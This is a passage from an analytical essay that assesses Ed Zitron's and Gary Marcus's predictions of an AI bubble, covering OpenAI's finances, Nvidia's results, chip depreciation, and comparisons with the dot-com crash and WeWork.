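Oracle borrowed heavily to expand, so it would still owe the money if OpenAI stopped paying. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, published in June 2026, Zitron (2026) recommended his guide to how "OpenAI Kills Oracle". Investors have since come to share the worry, and Oracle's shares are now about two-thirds below their September 2025 level. The fall does not mean Oracle will go bankrupt, so the forecast is still unresolved, but it has held up better than most of his others.

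"Let AI Burn" extends the argument to the rest of the industry. Zitron calls the AI bubble an OpenAI bubble, because investors' belief in everything from AI profits to the demand for chips depends on OpenAI's continued growth. He estimates that 70% of the AI industry's revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic spending investors' money on computing. He compares a possible OpenAI failure to that of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in 2008 revealed how much debt the financial system had taken on. Eight months earlier, he had told Bateman that he didn't expect anything as bad as the 2008 financial crisis, since banks and insurers were less exposed. He thought the main losers would be ordinary people who had bought Nvidia shares near their peak.

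Microsoft's results give some idea of the danger to the largest companies. In *Running Dry*, Zitron notes that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in its latest quarter. According to Luu, Microsoft's revenue was $173 billion in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI accounts for about 12% of it. Losing that revenue would hurt Microsoft and leave it with data centers to fill, but its profit over the same six months was $79 billion.

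Zitron accepts that the hyperscalers would survive and told Bateman that he had never said otherwise, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his 2024 warning about ruin for big tech. He argues that AI will never repay what these companies are spending on it. In 2025 he calculated that big tech would need $2 trillion of additional revenue from AI by 2030 to make the investment worthwhile. Spending has accelerated since then. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to October figures from Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

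The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Yet Alphabet's profit rose 30% to $80 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Luu. These can both be true because companies depreciate what they build over time, so much of the expense has not yet been deducted from profits. Depreciation may already be slowing Meta's profit growth, since its profit grew only 10% in the same period while its revenue grew 30%.

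### Errors in the calculations

Zitron's readers often value him for doing the math, so mistakes in it matter. He tried to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue by adding up what the company's published figures implied for each part of the year. His total of $3.6 billion seemed too low to fit Anthropic's claims, which suggested that something was wrong with those claims.

In a passage quoted by Luu, the journalist Timothy B. Lee found date errors in the spreadsheet. Zitron had left out February 1–10 and counted March 1–10 twice, errors that nearly cancel out. He had also treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one, and skipped the days from then until November 1. These last two mistakes removed about six weeks, at a time when Anthropic was growing fast. Its revenue was about $330 million a month earlier in 2025 and reached $700 million in December, so the missing weeks were worth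 roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Adding them would bring the total to between $4.1 billion and $4.6 billion. Lee concluded that Anthropic's numbers are consistent once the dates are corrected.

Writing in The Argument, Piper identified a different kind of mistake by Zitron. He had called OpenAI's subscriptions "deeply unprofitable" after finding people who used $1,000 to $2,000 worth of its coding tool in a week on a plan that costs $200 a month. A customer who used $2,000 worth every week would get about 40 times what they pay for. Piper points out that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest guests and can still make a profit on the rest. Zitron would need to know the average use to tell whether the subscriptions lose money, and he can't infer much about that from the heaviest users.

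She also objects that he makes claims that weaken each other. He says the companies are building far more data centers than they can fill, but also that many of the promised ones are late or will never exist. Both may be partly true, but every canceled data center reduces the oversupply he predicts. She would rather he asked whether coding, where the models are clearly useful, is a large enough market to pay for the whole build-out. She thinks it probably isn't, unless AI keeps improving.

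Piper doubted that Zitron regularly tests the tools he writes about. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron answered critics who say he has never used LLMs, though he didn't name her. He wrote that he occasionally experiments with them, and described spending half an hour using one to fix his son's *Minecraft* add-on. Piper had used Claude to reproduce academic papers, so Zitron's example is weak evidence of what the models are worth to people who pay for them.

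### Zitron's record of predictions

To review Zitron's predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of them, without asking it to favor right or wrong ones. Luu then read or skimmed the posts, dropped some predictions that ChatGPT had misread, and left out any that could not be proved wrong.

Several of Zitron's other predictions were badly wrong. He wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its chatbot, Gemini, was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million users by the deadline. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", apparently because an outside firm had estimated that Facebook was losing users. Meta's revenue grew 22% the next year. He also expected Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models, to sell cheaply. According to Luu's entry, quoted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai,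 2026), Zitron thought even $10 billion was implausible. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion.

The Cursor sale refutes his forecast about the price but is weaker evidence against his economic argument. According to 新智元's *Cursor，即将彻底消失* (2026), a Chinese news report, Cursor had annual revenue of about $4 billion, and SpaceX mostly wanted its data on how programmers work. SpaceX's willingness to pay 15 times revenue for data to train its own AI doesn't show that Cursor can cover its costs.

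Luu declined to score Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, so critics who call the forecast a failure are wrong. Luu left it out because OpenAI itself expected to keep losing money, and a company in that position has to raise more or fail. That is fair, but it means the review gives Zitron no credit for a forecast that came true.

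The review has other weaknesses, some of which Luu admits. Luu wrote it after four hours of sleep, expected it to contain several errors, and corrected one after a reader said Zitron had probably meant a different model. Luu is also more interested in what AI can do than in which companies survive, and calls the possible collapse of one of them "pretty uninteresting". Zitron's misses are good evidence that he is overconfident, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI can pay Oracle.

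Zitron's worst habit is setting dates. Asked when the bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026", according to Tsai. AI shares peaked in early October, so he was at least three months too early. That would be respectable for a single forecast, but Piper lists six earlier occasions when he said the end was near. He has since written that attaching dates "isn't super useful", while standing by his prediction. Even so, he titled his last premium newsletter of 2025 "How The AI Bubble Bursts In 2026", and less than four weeks of 2026 remain.

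## How the two compare AI with the dot-com bubble

Neither Zitron nor Marcus expects an AI crash to follow the path of the dot-com crash, when investors lost their money but the internet kept growing and other companies went on to use some of the cables. Zitron thinks AI will leave almost nothing useful behind, and Marcus thinks the lasting fortunes will come from a different kind of AI. Other people who accept that AI is a bubble often take comfort from the dot-com crash, because a similar AI crash would hurt shareholders but leave everyone else with plenty of cheap computing power.

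### Zitron's argument that AI is worse

Zitron made his case in January 2026, first in an essay, *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), and then in a four-part podcast series, *AI Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026). He says he began the research hoping to prove himself wrong.

In the first episode, Zitron disputes the idea that the dot-com crash turned out fine. Telecom companies cut nearly 318,000 jobs in 2001, Microsoft's shares took about 17 years to regain their peak, and the tech sector's share of employment didn't pass its bubble-era level until 2015. He argues that the fiber laid during the bubble didn't justify these losses, because companies could have spent the money more slowly and thoughtfully. That is a reasonable objection to any bubble, but it doesn't show that an AI bubble would be worse.

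Zitron's first reason for thinking so is that the dot-com ideas were sound. Pets.com and the grocery delivery company Webvan failed because they grew too fast and lost $2 for every dollar of revenue, but Chewy and Instacart later made similar ideas work. In 2000 only about 52% of Americans were online, mostly on slow connections, so web companies had good reason to expect more customers. Zitron argues that AI companies can't expect the same growth in customers because almost anyone with an internet connection can already use ChatGPT for free.

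This is one of his better arguments, but people with good access to a product may still wait until it is good enough, and AI models have improved quickly. OpenAI's monthly revenue roughly doubled between March and November 2026, although nearly everyone who wanted to try ChatGPT could have done so years earlier.

Zitron is right that far more money is at stake now than in the dot-com bubble. By his figures, Pets.com's value peaked at $400 million and Webvan's at $8 billion. OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 150 times their combined peak, before adjusting for inflation. Zitron puts inflation-adjusted US venture capital investment at $344.5 billion for 1997 to 2000 and $338.3 billion for 2025 alone. About half of the 2025 money went to AI.

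### Marcus, WeWork and a different kind of AI

Marcus seldom discusses the dot-com crash in detail. He is more likely to mention WeWork, which rented offices on long leases and let them out for short periods. Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019. It published its IPO prospectus that August, but abandoned the IPO within weeks because investors were put off by its losses and its founder's conflicts of interest. A rescue deal in October valued it at about $8 billion.

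In October 2026 Marcus asked in a headline whether the leading AI companies had reached their own "WeWork moment". He cited the price wars, doubts about OpenAI's revenue figures, a copyright ruling against AI companies, and their possible liability for damage done by poorly controlled AI agents. These are reasons to pay less for the companies, but WeWork is an example of a more specific risk, that a valuation can collapse once the public sees the accounts. Anthropic has now published its accounts and sold shares, and in early December the shares traded well above the offer price.

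The comparison with WeWork may fit OpenAI better. WeWork owed rent for years, while many of its tenants could leave at short notice. OpenAI has similarly promised to pay for computing power for years, but its subscribers can cancel next month. Marcus won't know whether the comparison holds until OpenAI's IPO.

In a June 2026 exchange about the internet's boom and bust, Marcus predicted that the fortunes would go to a different kind of AI, not to LLMs. This differs from the dot-com story, in which Amazon's investors had to survive a crash but Amazon didn't need a different kind of internet. Marcus expects today's technology itself to lose out, as his theory of AI implies. His prediction will be hard to judge if the successor is a hybrid that includes an LLM, especially if OpenAI or Google builds it.

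### Demand and the people paying for it

Most of the fiber in the United States was unlit after the crash. AI companies, by contrast, complain that they have too few chips. Zitron doubts that a shortage explains the limits Anthropic puts on its customers' use, and thinks the company can't afford to serve them. Both could be true, because a busy chip may still lose money. It might be answering free users' questions, or training a model that a better one will replace within a year. Full use is good evidence that there is no glut yet, but weak evidence of profit. A steep fall in chip rental prices would be a clearer warning, as the collapse in carriers' prices was between 2000 and 2002.

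Piper rejects the idea that March 2000 will repeat, because she thinks today's AI is already worth paying for. She pays $100 a month for Claude and says she gets well over that much value from it. In The Argument, she estimates that American software engineers and testers earn about $250 billion a year, so making them more productive is valuable. This answers Zitron's claim that people don't really want the product, but investors may still have overpaid, as those who bought Amazon's shares at their peak did. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend up to about $740 billion this year, nearly three times Piper's estimate of what those engineers and testers earn.

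Telecom carriers borrowed much of the money they spent on fiber. The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, which makes them much safer customers than the carriers were. Zitron accepts that they are very profitable but points out that they have begun to borrow too.

Nvidia's latest results partly support his concern. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else, including specialist AI clouds, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Judging by the growth rates, these other buyers' share of data center revenue rose from about 31% to 44% in a year. Nvidia now depends less on a few rich companies, but some of the other buyers, such as CoreWeave, borrow heavily to buy chips, much as the telecom carriers borrowed to lay fiber.

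### How long the chips last

Zitron asks listeners to imagine that all the fiber had become useless "in five or six years at best". If a company buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, depreciation reduces its profit by $16.7 billion a year. Over three years, the reduction is $33.3 billion a year. If the company plans on six years but has to scrap the chips after three, it must take a write-down, which means deducting the $50 billion still on its books all at once.

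Zitron says that the big companies spread the cost of their chips over five to six years. If the chips last that long, there is no hidden loss. He also says that chips are obsolete a year or so after installation, but a chip can keep earning money after Nvidia releases a better one.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made a stronger version of this criticism in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of only two or three years, and estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers were still making heavy use of chips it had released in 2020. This is good evidence of how long chips last during a shortage. In a glut, the revenue from an old chip might not cover the cost of its electricity, so nobody can settle the question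 while demand is this strong.

Zitron says the chips have no large-scale use besides AI. Scientists and film studios could use some of them, but probably not millions. The obvious use after a crash, though, is still AI. A company that bought chips from a bankrupt owner at a tenth of the original price could charge much less and still make money. Piper expects owners of computing power to do well even if a free model destroyed OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses, because people would still need somewhere to run it. Zitron thinks there would be no customers left. That is hard to believe when OpenAI alone takes in about $4 billion a month, although some of its customers are startups that depend on investors' money.

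Zitron also accepts that some data centers would survive as "powered shells", which are empty buildings with an electricity supply. These could be worth quite a lot, like the empty conduit that Odlyzko thought later fiber builders had reused. But chips and servers account for most of the cost of an AI data center, and they age much faster than optical fiber. An AI crash would probably leave useful things behind, but they would be worth a smaller share of what investors had spent than those left by the dot-com crash.

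### Nvidia, Cisco and Lucent

Zitron argues that the dot-com market spread its risk over many companies, while today's depends on Nvidia, which made up about 7% of the S&P 500 when he recorded the series. In September 2000 the largest technology company in the index was Cisco, a network equipment maker, at 3.1%. But by his own figures, the five largest technology companies made up about 11% of the index then, so the dot-com risk was less spread out than he suggests.

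Events in November were a test of Zitron's claim that a panic over Nvidia would drag down the whole market. Dina (2026) reported in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* that Nvidia lost $2.6 trillion in value in seven weeks. Its shares then jumped 31% in a day when Huang returned, adding about $1 trillion, Hong (2026) reported in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. These figures imply that Nvidia had lost about 45% of its value. With Nvidia at 7% of the S&P 500, that loss would directly take only about 3% off the index, which fell more than 11% from its peak. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) described a general slide in technology shares amid growing doubts about AI. The market does react strongly to news about Nvidia, as Zitron said, but other AI companies were falling for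 separate reasons.

Burry has also compared Nvidia with Cisco, which briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Cisco sold equipment to companies that were racing to build, as Nvidia does now, and Cisco's sales fell sharply when its customers stopped building. Its share price didn't return to its 2000 peak until December 2025.

Cisco's price was much higher relative to its profit, though. Cisco was worth about 200 times its annual profit at the peak. Nvidia was worth about $4.2 trillion after Huang's return, or 16 times its latest quarterly profit scaled up to a year. Nvidia's investors mostly need its profit not to collapse, whereas Cisco's needed enormous growth. Burry's comparison therefore depends on whether customers keep buying at this rate.

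Lucent, a large equipment maker, was one of the suppliers that lost money on vendor financing, after lending to customers such as Winstar. Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers instead. In September 2025 it said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, though it later settled on about $30 billion. A customer doesn't have to repay an investment in its shares, so the deal can't push it into default the way a loan can. Nvidia could still lose all the money, but it earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, whereas Lucent reported a profit of $1.2 billion for all of 2000.

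Nvidia's purchase commitments would add to the damage if it lost OpenAI as a customer. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion. About $390 billion of that is for supplies, equal to nine months of revenue at the rate Nvidia forecasts for its next quarter. In 2001, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory after ordering far more parts than it needed.

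Lucent and Nortel, another equipment maker, had to correct their reported revenue after the boom. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is now examining Nvidia's accounting. Dina notes that the investigation is at an early stage and isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

### What Zitron predicted from the comparison

The podcast series contains several forecasts, and only some of them can be checked before a crash.

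| Forecast in January 2026 | Deadline | Needs a crash first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia will need over $90 billion a quarter to keep growing 50% a year | January 2027 | No |
| OpenAI will run out of money | January 2027 | No |
| Nvidia can't reach $500–600 billion a year | 2028 | No |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta will write down many billions of dollars of assets | "Within the next few years" | No |
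| Nvidia will lose 40–90% of its revenue, perhaps within a couple of quarters | None | Yes, a crash in demand |
| Data centers will be emptied or left unfinished | None | Yes |

Nvidia passed the first figure about six months early. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July and $115.8 billion for the next one, up 103% from a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, which has an extra week. Without that week, the forecast works out to about $483 billion a year, just short of the range that Zitron said "can't happen". He will be wrong unless sales stall in 2027. OpenAI probably had well over $100 billion left at the end of September, so it is very unlikely to run out of money by January.

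Nvidia's doubled revenue is weaker evidence against the forecast of a 40–90% loss. It shows that customers are still buying, but not that they are earning back what they spend. The telecom suppliers also had record sales in 2000, and the following year JDS Uniphase, which made fiber-optic components, reported a 35% fall in sales in a single quarter. Still, Nvidia has grown so much that a 40% loss would leave it with about $69 billion a quarter, more than the $57 billion it had most recently reported when Zitron made the prediction. A 90% loss would leave less than $12 billion.

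Zitron's forecast of write-downs is harder to judge. He says each of the big companies will have to write down "upwards of $100 billion", whether or not the bubble bursts, because Nvidia releases better chips every year. But ordinary depreciation already allows for some loss of value, so a write-down is necessary only if the chips lose their earning power faster than the accounts assume. He gave the companies a few years, so no one can show that the forecast is wrong before about 2028.

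Zitron predicts empty data centers only after a crash, which he doesn't think has happened. On November 20, four days after Marcus wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped, Zitron wrote in *Bursting Bubbles* (Zitron, 2026) that it "is yet to burst". A busy data center in December 2026 is therefore not evidence against his prediction.
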